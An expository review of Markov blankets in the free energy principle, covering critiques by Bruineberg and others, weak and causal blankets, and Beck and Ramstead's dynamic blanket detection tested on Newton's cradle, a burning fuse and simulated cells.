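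With J₀ = 1 and ΔJ = 0, all couplings are equal, so influences are symmetric and the system is in equilibrium. The conditional mutual information is then exactly zero. In equilibrium, the probability of a state depends on its energy, and without direct links between the inside and the outside, the energy is the sum of one term for the inside and the blanket and another for the blanket and the outside. With ΔJ = 0.3, the couplings are asymmetric and the conditional mutual information is positive for both J₀ = 0 and J₀ = 1. It rises with entropy production, which measures how different the process looks when run backwards. The effect is strongest for J₀ = 1, near the transition between order and disorder.

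The correlation with entropy production holds for these random networks, but it is not a law, since the circular loop with equal couplings is out of equilibrium and has an exact blanket. Departure from equilibrium only removes the guarantee of a blanket. The tests also use small systems, and Aguilera and colleagues describe the suggestion that blankets appear in larger systems as speculation. Pearson's chemical spots are a larger nonlinear test.

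### Weak blankets in large systems

Dalton Sakthivadivel tried to prove that suggestion in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022). Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, presents the result as a proof that sparse coupling leads to blankets. He is defending the free energy principle against Raja and colleagues, who argued that the principle cannot describe systems without blankets and that some interesting systems have none. Ramstead accepts the logic of their argument but rejects the second premise. He reports that, as the number of variables increases, the probability of finding a blanket between subsets approaches 1 for essentially all systems, linear or not.

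These blankets are "soft", meaning not entirely sealed. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from a perfect blanket, with densely coupled systems at the other extreme, and it tends to zero as the system grows. The reply therefore concedes that exact blankets may not exist at any finite size. Ramstead considers the softness an advantage because it may allow for boundaries whose material keeps changing, such as those of candle flames, which Friston had excluded.

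How reassuring a small index is depends on whether it averages dependence or adds it up, which Ramstead doesn't specify. A thousand separate copies of the one-way chain, with all the x variables outside and all the y variables inside, give a million pairs of one outside and one inside variable. Only a thousand of those pairs, or 0.1%, remain dependent given the boundary, and that proportion falls as copies are added. But the total conditional mutual information is 1.1 bits and grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the share screened stays at about 95%.

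A theorem that applies to essentially all large systems would also weaken the case for using blankets to find individuals. If nearly every division of a large system has a soft blanket, finding one is little evidence of where an organism ends. A detector would have to compare degrees of screening, and would still have the problem that a system can have many blankets.

### Path blankets and causal blankets

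The other defence does not rely on a steady state. Ramstead agrees that Raja and colleagues are largely right about the limits of the version of the theory based on steady-state distributions, but points out that there are other versions. In the version based on paths, the one-way chain and the common source both have exact blankets. The counterexamples of Biehl and Aguilera do not apply to this version because they concern single instants, and Aguilera and colleagues say explicitly that their two nonlinear tests do not consider paths.

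When the equations are available, establishing a path blanket adds nothing to what one already learns from the couplings and the noise. When they aren't, establishing one takes far more data than a test on snapshots does.

Second, the history has to be complete. If one records b in the one-way chain only once per unit of time, its unrecorded movements between readings still affect y, and x still provides information about them. Conditioning on a single reading is the extreme case, which leaves the partial correlation of −0.04. Tests of a path blanket on sampled data should therefore find some remaining dependence even if the theory is right. Noise that acts on both sides at once would also create dependence that even a complete record of the boundary could not remove.

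Third, a path blanket can be trivial. The coupled Lorenz systems have no noise, so the equation for b₁ gives x₁ exactly from the blanket's values and rate of change:

x₁ = (db₁/dt)/10 + (b₁ + b₂)/2

The equation for x₁ then gives x₂, as long as b₁ is not zero. The boundary's history therefore determines the whole inside and, by the same steps, the whole outside. Nothing about either remains uncertain, so they are independent given the history. A badly placed boundary would also give conditional independence if its history determined everything else.

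In *Causal blankets*, Rosas and colleagues start from two processes that the investigator has already separated, instead of from a set of boundary variables, and build the boundary from those processes' histories. The sensory part is the smallest summary of the outside's past that keeps everything relevant to predicting the inside's next state, given the inside's own past. The active part is the corresponding summary of the inside's past for predicting the outside. In the one-way chain, if x is the outside and b and y together are the inside, the sensory part is the present value of x, and the active part is empty because the inside never affects x.

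This construction requires neither a steady state nor a memoryless system, so it still works when old influences persist on both sides, where the single-instant condition fails. Rosas and colleagues show that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, so the existence of one cannot show that the investigator divided the system in a sensible place. They concede that blankets vary in how well they separate the two processes, and relate this to integrated information, a measure of how much the two predict jointly beyond what they predict separately. That measure can only help rank candidate divisions, which have to come from somewhere else.

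## How the blanket depends on the model and its variables

A system that has exact Markov blankets, and so avoids the failures of conditional independence that arise away from equilibrium, will usually have a great many of them. Which one investigators find depends on how they describe the system and which part they call the inside. Bruineberg and colleagues made this central to their critique, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2022 with 35 commentaries.

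### Contour lines and rivers

Bruineberg and colleagues think that Markov blankets began as a descriptive device, something like the contour lines a cartographer adds to a map to show height. They think the free energy literature now treats blankets as real features of the world, like the rivers on the map.

Their first example, adapted from Pearl, is a burglar alarm. The alarm responds to power surges and to movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Once the states of both are known, learning about the cat or Gloria does not change the probability that he calls. The alarm and the tinnitus do not form a physical boundary around the call. If the modeller adds the battery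 in John's phone to the model, it joins the blanket, and whether to add it depends on what the model is for.

In the free energy literature, the meaning of "Markov blanket" can change within a page. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Allen and Friston first write that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The term has shifted from a way of describing organisms to something that keeps them in existence.

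Bruineberg and colleagues separate two research projects that use the same mathematics. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a network of variables to estimate something hidden, such as brain activity from magnetic fields outside the head, and any blanket belongs to the scientist's network. In "inference within a model", one part of the network represents an agent that infers the state of another part, and the blanket is the agent's actual boundary. Friston's soup belongs to the second project. They think this project could be worthwhile, but only with a further premise that connects the structure of the model to the structure of the world, and the success of blankets in statistics does not support that premise.

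This objection is weaker for simulations than for organisms. Equations fully define a simulated soup, so one cannot mistake them for something else. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest a modest reading, in which such simulations formalise a boundary in an idealised world, as Beer did in the Game of Life. However, the matrix of couplings from which Friston read the blanket is a further abstraction that depends on which forces and what threshold he used. For numerical detection, the remaining question is how far such choices determine the result.

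### The hammer and the knee

Their most detailed example is the reflex that makes a leg kick when a doctor taps the knee. The network has seven variables, and the patient can also move the leg deliberately:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement
patient's intention → motor command from the brain → spinal neurons
someone else's kick → leg movement

The usual method, which takes a variable's parents, children and co-parents, gives a blanket for any variable chosen as the inside. The model in the third row of the table has an eighth variable, the tendon, between the hammer and the neurons.

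| Network | Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven variables | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | doctor's intention, leg movement, kick |
| Seven variables | spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, kick | both intentions |
| Tendon added | motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, tendon | doctor's intention, hammer, leg movement, kick |

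In the first row, the doctor's hammer is part of the boundary around the patient's motor command, because the hammer and the command both act on the spinal neurons. If the spinal neurons are chosen as the inside instead, the patient's intention falls outside, along with the doctor's. The recipe can't distinguish the two intentions, since they occupy equivalent positions in the network. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the spinal neurons are then inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer, which would make them a very unusual kind of agent.

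One could object that the seven-variable network is too coarse, because the hammer acts on the neurons only through the tendon. Adding the tendon does move the hammer outside. But a finer model would replace the tendon with a nerve signal, and a still finer one would replace the signal with the chemicals at the last synapse. As the philosopher Michael Anderson points out, there is always a cause even closer to the brain. The data may also limit the detail of a model. If a brain scanner records small blocks of tissue, a model built from its data can't have single neurons as variables, so no blanket in that model can be the boundary of a neuron.

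Even when the network and the inside are fixed, the labels of the blanket variables depend on which definition is used. Under the rule Friston applied to his soup, the hammer in the first row is sensory because something outside influences it, and the patient's intention is active because nothing outside does. Demekas, Parr and Friston (2020) instead call the parents of internal states sensory and their children active. Under that rule, the patient's intention is sensory, and the hammer has no label because it is neither a parent nor a child of the motor command.

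### Counting blankets

In each row of the table, the inside was chosen before the blanket was identified. Bruineberg and colleagues show the same thing with an abstract network of 20 variables. The blanket of the variable x₁₀ has six members, including x₉. If x₉ is chosen as the inside instead, x₁₀ becomes part of its blanket. Neither blanket includes either of the two variables designated as observations, so the "sensory" states of both supposed agents are unobserved in the example.

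Local interactions guarantee that every variable has a blanket. One example is a noisy Game of Life in which each cell has a small, independent chance of updating wrongly, and each cell at each step is a separate node. A node has 9 parents one step earlier and 9 children one step later, and the children have 24 other parents. These 42 nodes are its blanket. A ten-by-ten grid with joined edges, run for 100 steps, has 10,000 nodes, each with its own blanket, and most of these nodes are not at the edge of anything.

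Sets of variables have blankets too, and there are far more sets than variables. Take a row of 100 units in which each unit and its neighbours influence each other with strength 1/2, as in the three-variable symmetric chain. This system is in equilibrium, so every missing coupling gives an exact conditional independence. Any non-empty subset of the first 50 units therefore has an exact blanket, consisting of the units next to it, with at least 49 units outside both. There are about 10¹⁵ such subsets. They include a block of ten adjacent units, whose blanket has at most two members, and ten units scattered along the row, whose blanket can have 20. Both satisfy the definition, so preferring the block requires a further criterion, such as a thin boundary or a simple description.

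Combining the blankets of different variables does not produce one natural boundary either. In the comments on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader considers nine variables in a three-by-three grid, with arrows pointing right and down. The top left variable's blanket contains the two variables it points to. The top right variable's blanket contains the top middle, centre and middle right variables. The two blankets share only the top middle variable. Knowing it makes the two corners independent, but it is not a blanket for either corner, because each corner also directly influences the variable below it.

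### Does it matter that there are many?

Some philosophers welcome the fact that a system can have more than one blanket. Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue that the mind ends at the sensory surface and can only infer what lies beyond it. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Andy Clark replies that the Markov property in living things does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary, and that this favours the view that the mind can extend into the body and the surroundings. They drew opposite conclusions from the same formalism, which suggests that their disagreement came from their other premises.

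One commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues replies more generally that a theory of agents should not be expected to yield a single boundary, and that using extra assumptions to choose one is neither arbitrary nor a reason to consider that boundary only a useful fiction. This is convincing for nested boundaries, such as those of a person, a liver and a liver cell, where a physiologist who studies livers has good reason to choose the liver's.

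The target article already answers the point about assumptions. Bruineberg and colleagues object to crediting the mathematics with conclusions that depend on extra premises, not to the premises themselves. They quote a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others that describes blankets as "a result of the system's dynamics" but later refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". They also point out that half a cell has a blanket, which describes something quite different from the blanket of the whole cell. The reply about nested agents explains why there might be three boundaries where one was expected, but not what to do with 10¹⁵ of them.

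Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket in a model. But they think that dividing blankets sharply into two kinds neglects a continuum between instrumental and ontological interpretations. In a simulation, one could place a boundary on that continuum by changing the grid spacing, the threshold and the summary variables and seeing whether the boundary moves. There is more reason to attribute a boundary to the system if it stays in place than if it appears under only one setting.

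### One system, several verdicts

The blanket can depend heavily on the choice of variables, even when nobody disputes how the system works. For example, let B be a fair bit, and let the internal state X and the external state Y both copy it exactly. X and Y share 1 bit of information. Given B, they share 0 bits because B determines both, so B is an exact blanket.

Now suppose that the investigator records R, a reading of B that is wrong 10% of the time, instead of B itself. R leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B. Since X and Y both equal B, they share all of that uncertainty:

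I(X;Y|R) = H(B|R) = 0.47 bits

The system is the same, but its boundary now fails the test. The table also includes two other ways of recording the system, in which each reading has an independent 10% chance of error. Information is measured in bits.

| What the investigator records | I(X;Y) | Given the recorded boundary | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and B exactly | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| X and Y exactly, one reading of B | 1 | 0.47 | 53% |
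| X and Y exactly, three readings of B | 1 | 0.14 | 86% |
| One reading each of X, Y and B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 72% |

With a cutoff of 0.1 bits, an investigator would accept the boundary in the last row and reject it in the third, although the third row contains more information about the system and the boundary removes a larger share of the dependence there. The errors in the last row hide much of the dependence that the boundary is supposed to remove.

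Even if B is the real boundary and R is only a poor measurement of it, an investigator can end up using a variable like R in a simulation. One can record any simulated variable exactly, but the investigator doesn't know in advance which one is B, and usually replaces a candidate boundary with a summary, such as an average or a rounded value. A summary that matches B nine times in ten, with errors equally likely for both values, behaves exactly like R.

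Exact records create a different problem, because X, Y and B are then identical columns in the table. Given any one of them, the other two share 0 bits, so X passes as a blanket between B and Y. Only an intervention can tell them apart, since changing B changes X and Y, but changing X changes neither B nor Y. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another of the commentaries, objects that the flexible definition of Friston's blankets obscures this difference between inference from observation and inference from intervention. It concludes that an agent needs a causal representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions have caused, which places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". That proposal is about how agents think, but the distinction between observing and intervening also applies to cells in a grid, which need not think.

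### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue that the free energy principle is just a way to generalise Bayesian inference to every domain using the Markov blanket formalism. A modeller can partition a system, call the variables between the two sides sensory and active, and then describe the inside as if it inferred the state of the outside. They conclude that the principle is less general than its proponents claim. They add that active inference, the associated account of perception and action, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

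Bruineberg and colleagues mention such a case. In 2020, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed that an engine coupled to a Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the engine's speed, performs active inference. They asked what anyone gains from describing the engine in terms of perception and action. If the description fits a governor and an animal equally well, the fit is poor evidence that either has a mind.

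Boundary detection faces the same difficulty when the investigator chooses the partition after seeing the data. There are 55,980 ways to label ten columns as inside, boundary or outside with at least one column of each kind. If the columns are independent coin flips, every labelling gives an exact blanket, because there is no dependence to remove. Measuring the share of dependence that the boundary removes, as Pearson does, excludes this case. But if one labelling in a hundred passes this stricter test by luck, trying all of them still produces about 560 successes.

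Passing the test is stronger evidence that a partition picks out an individual when fewer arbitrary partitions pass. If every true individual passes, a pass multiplies the odds that one has found an individual by only 1.05 when 95% of arbitrary partitions also pass, and by 100 when 1% do.

Ramstead replies that essentially all large, sparsely coupled systems have weak blankets. This may protect the scope of the principle, but it worsens the detection problem, because the multiplier gets closer to 1 as more systems and partitions have blankets.

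### What to fix before the search

A claim to have found a boundary is testable only if the search could have failed, so the investigator has to make several choices before looking at the results. These include the list of variables, with any summaries of the inside, boundary and outside, and any starting set or size, such as the eight internal subsystems that Friston specified for his soup. Otherwise an investigator who gets 0.47 bits with one set of choices can keep trying others until the number falls.

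The time step matters because influence travels further between records when they are further apart. In the Game of Life, a collar one cell wide stops influence from crossing it within one step. If the investigator records only every second step, a cell depends on the 25 cells within two places of it instead of 9, and influence can cross the collar between records without being fully accounted for by the collar's recorded states.

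The tolerance needs a number and a unit, because absolute information and the share removed can rank the same records differently, as in the last two rows of the table. Whether a candidate blanket passes also depends on the probability distribution. Suppose that B is 1 only one time in a hundred, and R is still wrong 10% of the time. The dependence that R leaves falls from 0.47 to 0.06 bits, which passes a tolerance of 0.1 bits, although R removes only 31% of the dependence instead of 53%. If B never changes during the recorded run, every candidate passes. An investigator who chooses the starting states or the stretch of the run after the fact can therefore obtain a blanket without finding a better boundary.

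Researchers don't know the right settings for a new system in advance, but they can tune them on some runs and then apply them unchanged to others. Van der Wijngaart's preregistered test failed in two runs, but he could have reported success in every run if he had been free to redefine his reference family afterwards.

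## Learning moving boundaries from data: dynamic Markov blanket detection

A flame travelling along a fuse is made of different material from one moment to the next. If a Markov blanket must consist of the same elements throughout, the flame has none, which is why Friston excluded candle flames. Organisms also replace their material, only more slowly. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, concludes that stable blankets are not a feature of organisms, because living systems, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries.

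Beck and Ramstead think the problem is the assumption that a blanket must stay fixed. Under this assumption, no travelling wave counts as a thing, but any segment of an unlit fuse does, whatever its temperature, because it has a fixed blanket. Their algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, lets the elements of a boundary change over time and selects boundaries that make the whole system simple to describe.

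### A boundary that moves through matter

Before turning to data, Beck and Ramstead work out what a moving boundary would mean for a flame. They define the boundary as the point y_b(t) that separates the burned part of the fuse from the unburned part, and require the temperature there to equal the ignition temperature θ. Combined with the usual equation for heat spreading along a solid, this gives

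∂T/∂t = ∂²T/∂y² − hT + q(t) δ(y − y_b(t))

Here h is the rate at which the fuse loses heat to its surroundings, and the last term is a heat source at the moving boundary, with strength q(t) chosen to keep the temperature there at θ. For a flame of constant speed v, the equation has a solution in which the temperature falls off exponentially on both sides of the boundary, more steeply ahead than behind, and q = θ√(v² + 4h), so a faster flame needs a stronger source. This temperature profile keeps its shape as it moves along the fuse, so the equation describes an object that persists without retaining any of its material.

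This calculation takes the flame's position and speed as inputs. It shows what must happen in a system for a boundary of a chosen kind to exist, but, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge, it does not determine which parts of a given system make up an object. To do that, they need a model they can fit to recorded data.

### Hidden summaries and changing labels

The model contains three small groups of hidden variables, which summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the interior (z). None of them is a column in the table of measurements. The algorithm infers them, much as a physicist summarises countless molecules by a temperature and a pressure. In the version that Beck and Ramstead fitted, the next values depend linearly on the present ones. Leaving out constant terms,

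s′ = A_ss s + A_sb b + noise
b′ = A_bs s + A_bb b + A_bz z + noise
z′ = A_zb b + A_zz z + noise

Neither the interior nor the environment appears in the other's equation. With four variables in each group, the full matrix A has 144 entries, and this rule sets 32 of them to zero. Because the boundary takes input from both sides, as in the symmetric three-variable chain, the zeros alone do not make s and z exactly independent given the history of b.

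The measurements come from many small elements, such as the balls of a toy or points along a fuse. Each element i has a label at each moment, S, B or Z, and the label determines which hidden group the element's reading depends on. For an element with label B, the reading is

y_i = C_B b + d_B + noise

and the other two labels have corresponding equations with s or z in place of b. One equation per label is often too few. Burned and unburned fuse both belong to a flame's environment, for example, but they look quite different. Beck and Ramstead therefore allow each label several "roles", each with its own matrix C.

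An element's label can change from one moment to the next, but not directly between S and Z. The table shows a small flame moving to the right along six points of a fuse.

| Moment | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Z | B | S | S | S |
| 2 | S | B | Z | B | S | S |
| 3 | S | S | B | Z | B | S |
| 4 | S | S | S | B | Z | B |

Point 4 starts in the environment, joins the boundary, moves to the interior, then returns to the boundary. Whether the model allows this labelling depends on the time step. If the data included only moments 1 and 3, point 4 would go straight from S to Z, which the model forbids, so the fit would have to use a different labelling.

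In the general form of the model, the probability that an element changes its label depends on the state of the boundary, so a boundary could in principle recruit new elements. Beck and Ramstead dropped this dependence to make the fitting tractable. In the version they tested, each element's label changes randomly over time, unaffected by the hidden summaries or neighbouring elements.

### Fitting by alternating updates

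The labels, the hidden trajectories and the parameters are all unknown at the start. The ideal score for a model would be log p(y), the log probability it assigns to the data after averaging over everything unknown. This is too expensive to compute, so the algorithm works with an approximate distribution q over the unknowns and uses the identity

log p(y) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ exact distribution of the unknowns given the data)

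KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. L(q) is therefore a lower bound on log p(y), known as the evidence lower bound. The algorithm raises it by updating one part of q at a time:

1. From the current hidden trajectories, calculate the probability of each label for every element at every moment.
2. From those probabilities, infer the trajectories of s, b and z.
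3. Update the parameters, such as the entries of A and C, and repeat.

In the first step, the restriction on label changes can outweigh the reading. Suppose the model currently predicts a reading of 0 for an environment element, 0.5 for a boundary element and 1 for an interior one, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an element reads 0.9. If all three labels were equally likely beforehand, the element would have an 87% probability of being interior and a 13% probability of being boundary. But if it was certainly in the environment a moment earlier, and environment elements stay there with probability 0.9 and join the boundary with probability 0.1, it cannot be interior yet, and the probability that it is boundary rises to 99.7%. The full calculation passes through the recording forwards and backwards, so later readings can also change the label probabilities at earlier times.

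The bound can have many local peaks, and the updates converge to a nearby one. Beck and Ramstead therefore ran 50 rounds of updates at least ten times for each system and kept the run with the highest bound. However, a small difference in the bound is weak evidence for preferring one boundary over another. The approximation treats labels and hidden trajectories as independent given the data, which they are not, and the resulting gap between the bound L and log p(y) may be larger for one solution than for another.

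### How simplicity selects a boundary

Allowing blankets to move multiplies the already enormous number of candidates. Beck and Ramstead note that detecting even fixed blankets is computationally hard (NP-hard), so they do not try to list them all. As an extra principle, they apply Occam's razor to the dynamics of the whole system, including the environment.

Occam's razor comes from the averaging in log p(y), which lowers the score of a more flexible model unless the flexibility improves the fit enough to compensate. For example, if a coin is fair, a particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads has probability 1/1,024. If its bias could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the same sequence has an average probability of only 1/2,772, because the flexible model gives more probability to lopsided sequences. For a sequence with nine heads, the flexible model does better,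 with a probability of 1/110 against 1/1,024.

The detection model applies the same kind of penalty to extra hidden variables and roles. A partition scores well if a few summary variables can account for all the measurements, and the fit can leave unneeded variables unused. Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it makes future observations less surprising, and they don't claim that the highest-scoring labels pick out metaphysically special things. For instance, calling a cluster of particles a proton lets one predict its charge and mass.

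However, this simplicity depends on the kind of model. A system with simple nonlinear laws can look complicated in a linear model, and its best partition could change with the model. Beck and Ramstead justify linear dynamics by the theory that a suitable nonlinear transformation can make any dynamics linear. In their model, the roles provide the nonlinearity. But such a transformation generally requires infinitely many variables, and the fitted models have about a dozen.

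The user also sets the maximum number of hidden variables and roles. In the notes to *pyDMBD*, a public copy of the code, the developer reports getting more sensible results with several roles per label, especially for travelling waves. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it means the expected answer has already influenced the settings.

### Newton's cradle

Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls that just touch. When the ball at one end swings down and hits the row, it stops, and the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated a cradle with five balls. In each run they displaced zero to three balls by the same random angle, then nudged every ball by a small random amount.

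The comparison method was a static detector based on the forces between balls, which Friston described in 2019. It always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. This is as expected, because the method infers the boundary from which balls exert forces on each other, and that is the same whichever balls are moving. The middle ball has the most links within two steps.

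The dynamic algorithm produced two common solutions. In the most frequent one, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the environment is the balls at rest. When one ball is swinging, the leftmost ball is the object until it strikes the row. It is then briefly labelled as boundary before it joins the environment, while the rightmost ball goes from environment to boundary to object. In the other common solution, the resting balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment. Balls that moved together always had the same label.

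Beck and Ramstead relate these solutions to two ways people see the cradle, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. This clearly improves on the static detector, whose answer does not depend on the motion. But they report neither how many runs ended in each solution nor the difference between the solutions' bounds, so it is hard to tell how strongly the data favour one description. If the difference is small, the cradle has two boundaries, and the choice between them could depend on the starting point of the fit.

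In the pendulum solution, the boundary usually contains no balls. The hidden variable b continues to evolve in the model, but it describes nothing in the data except during collisions. Outside collisions, there is no way to check whether the boundary screens the object from the environment, because there are no boundary measurements to condition on.

The hidden variables for the three groups were strongly correlated and persisted even when no ball carried the matching label. Beck and Ramstead consider this consistent with the idea that internal variables maintain a representation of the environment. A simpler explanation is that every ball in the cradle moves to the same rhythm of collisions, so any summaries of their motion will be correlated.

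### A burning fuse

The fuse test bears most directly on the turnover objection. Beck and Ramstead modelled the fuse as a row of fuel particles with slightly irregular spacing. Oxidizer diffuses in from the side, and a particle ignites when it reaches a critical temperature. They varied the fuel along the fuse, the oxidizer over time and the ignition temperature to produce flames with different average speeds. Some flames fluctuated regularly or irregularly, and some went out.

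The algorithm was trained on 200 flames, each sampled at 200 locations and 800 moments. Each sample gave the fuel concentration, oxidizer concentration and temperature, about 96 million numbers in all. The model had 12 roles and 12 hidden variables, four for each of the three groups. The best fit used only about six of the variables and seven of the roles, so the penalty on complexity had a visible effect.

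In this fit the object is the flame, the environment is the rest of the fuse, and the boundary has one role for the front of the reaction zone and another for the back. When a flame went out, the object label disappeared. The result is encouraging because the model does not represent location or require adjacent points to share a label, so the compact moving flame must come from the data. The boundary on each side of the flame is weaker evidence. The label rule requires a point to pass through B on its way from S to Z and back, so some layer between the flame and the rest would appear whether or not the reaction zone had distinct edges.

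The hidden variables were less intuitive. The interior variable, z, followed the rate of heat release with its sign reversed and had little relation to the flame's position. The environment's variable tracked the position best. Beck and Ramstead connect this to work that models agents as parts of their environments, and to the symmetry of their equations. A more mundane reason might be that the labels already record where the flame is, so encoding it in z would be redundant, while the state of the environment depends on how much of the fuse has burned.

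The symmetry also makes detection harder. Swapping s and z leaves the form of the equations and the label rule unchanged, so the user decides which side to call the "object" and which the "environment". In some runs on the fuse, the algorithm labelled the burned part behind the flame as the object and the region of heat release as the boundary. Beck and Ramstead call these solutions less sensible and report that the bound strongly favoured the flame solution, so here, unlike in the cradle, the score and human intuition clearly agree.

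### The Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell

The Lorenz system is a different kind of test because it has only one element. Its state is a point moving in three dimensions, which circles one of two lobes for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as object near the left lobe, as environment near the right lobe and as boundary during the crossing. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a phase transition, in which an object changes its identity as it passes through a boundary.

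The labels are reasonable, but they divide a trajectory into periods of time rather than separating one set of variables from another, since at any moment the whole system is inside, outside or in between. A simple rule with two cut-offs along the line between the lobes would probably give similar labels. In the notes to *pyDMBD*, the developer warns that, depending on its settings, the model may simply sort the readings into clusters with no dynamics, and recommends a setting that discourages this. The Lorenz result would be more informative alongside the labels from a plain clustering method.

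The last test uses Particle Lenia, in which particles attract or repel one another depending on distance. Disordered particles form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, while the nucleus tightens. Eight other particles move around between the nucleus and the membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects in a shared environment, each with two variables for its boundary and two for its interior. They also limited each label to one role to encourage compact objects.

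The fit used five of the 11 objects, which correspond to the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. An observer would probably count one cell with two main parts. The membrane counts as two objects because its behaviour changed, although it remained the same membrane. This agrees with Beck and Ramstead's definition, in which two objects are of the same type in the strong sense if their boundaries' trajectories have the same statistics, whatever is inside, so a membrane with flagella is a new type. The objects the algorithm finds here are thus closer to types than to individuals. As the cell pulsed, the eight inner particles regularly switched labels from nucleus to membrane and back, although their physical situation changed little.

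So the algorithm can keep the same label on an object while its elements change. But it might well find several objects in a creature that goes through distinct stages, such as a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. Beer's requirement that a glider's organisation recur has the same drawback.

### What a good fit can show

Beck and Ramstead judge success in these experiments by agreement with human intuition, which they list among the aims of any such method, along with a compact description. This is a fair standard for a first demonstration, since there is no agreed measure of the right boundary for a cradle. But they fitted each system on the complete data set, without setting aside runs to test whether the labels would hold for new ones. They compared their method only with the static detector, and only on the cradle.

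They think the algorithm partitions systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". One reason is that a linear model has to treat every nonlinear effect as noise, so its forecasts spread out too quickly. The labels also evolve independently of the summaries, so they become uninformative soon after the data stop. Suppose that at each step an element keeps its label with probability 0.9 if it is in the environment or interior and 0.8 if it is in the boundary, and otherwise moves to a neighbouring label, chosen with equal probability if there are two. An element that starts in the interior has a 51% chance of being there after ten steps and a 34% chance after 50, about the same as a random guess among three labels. The model would therefore forecast that a flame quickly dissolves into its surroundings, even if the real flame kept burning.

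This limitation is awkward because Beck and Ramstead justify labels by their power to predict. The fits show that the labels help to summarise a recording after the fact, but whether they help predict what the system will do next is still untested. That predictive advantage would distinguish a proton from an arbitrary cluster of particles.

A good fit also does not test whether a blanket exists, because the zeros between s and z are built into the model, whatever the data look like. If there is strong direct influence between what the algorithm labels as inside and outside, it will fit that influence as well as it can through the boundary variable or the noise, and will still return three labels. One could test the blanket by fitting a second model of the same size without the zeros and comparing the two bounds, but Beck and Ramstead report no such comparison. Pearson first finds chemical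 spots from their concentrations alone, then measures how well their boundaries screen the inside from the outside, so a boundary can fail the test.

Beck and Ramstead nevertheless consider that their simulations show "definitively" that one can model such objects within the free energy principle, and that this resolves the debate about flames and organisms. The fuse experiment answers the narrow form of the objection, because it gives a working description of an object that never keeps its material, using a boundary whose elements change.

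The commentary's claim about organisms is stronger, because an organism makes its own boundary. The interior of a cell produces new membrane as the old material breaks down, whereas a wave only passes through water that is already there. The general form of the model could partly represent this, since the boundary's state influences which elements join it. The fitted version omits that influence, so in the experiments nothing inside an object affects whether its boundary persists.

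### Reuse, and an application to cups

Besides the four published systems, the scripts in *pyDMBD* cover Friston's primordial soup and a flock of birds that splits up. The soup would be a useful comparison because Friston has already labelled it with his procedure, but Beck and Ramstead do not include results for either system in their paper. No independent replication of the four published experiments seems to have appeared.

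*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts dynamic Markov blanket detection to product design, treating the surface of a cup as a Markov blanket between the drink and the hand. The boundary that the data best support may not do what a designer needs, so Possati adds requirements, such as a range for the outer temperature, and subtracts a penalty from the evidence lower bound when the boundary's average readings miss their targets. The weight on each requirement grows as long as the boundary violates it.

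The tests use simulated cups of 30 nodes. Each node has seven measurements, such as temperature, heat flux and wall thickness, at each of 50 moments. The simulator generates the data from a linear model in which the terms directly linking inside and outside are already zero. The table gives the number of nodes that the algorithm labelled as boundary from the same data under different requirements.

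| Simulated data | Requirement | Boundary nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Double-walled cup, outside at about 31 °C | Espresso profile, outside at 40–55 °C | 3 |
| Double-walled cup, outside at about 31 °C | Travel-mug profile, outside at 22–38 °C | 21 |
| Single-walled tea cup | Outer target anywhere from 25 to 76 °C | 2 |
| Single-walled tea cup | Outer target of 80 °C | 11 |
| Nearly identical nodes | Espresso profile | 6 |
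| Nearly identical nodes | Travel-mug profile | 3 |

Possati interprets these changes as evidence that requirements help determine what kind of object something is. He takes the jump from 2 to 11 nodes to show that an object's type can change suddenly as requirements change gradually, although the jump occurs only at the last of the 18 targets tried. For boundary detection, the results illustrate how far a preference can move a boundary while the cup stays the same.

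The code is also much simpler than the method it extends. It averages each node's readings over time and assigns the node to the group with the closest centre, subject to the penalty. A single number replaces the dynamics matrix, and the program adjusts it according to the requirements. Shuffling the 50 time points would leave the labels unchanged, so the tests can't show whether the algorithm can follow a moving boundary. Possati describes the tests as an illustration of the theory's internal consistency, not as empirical validation.

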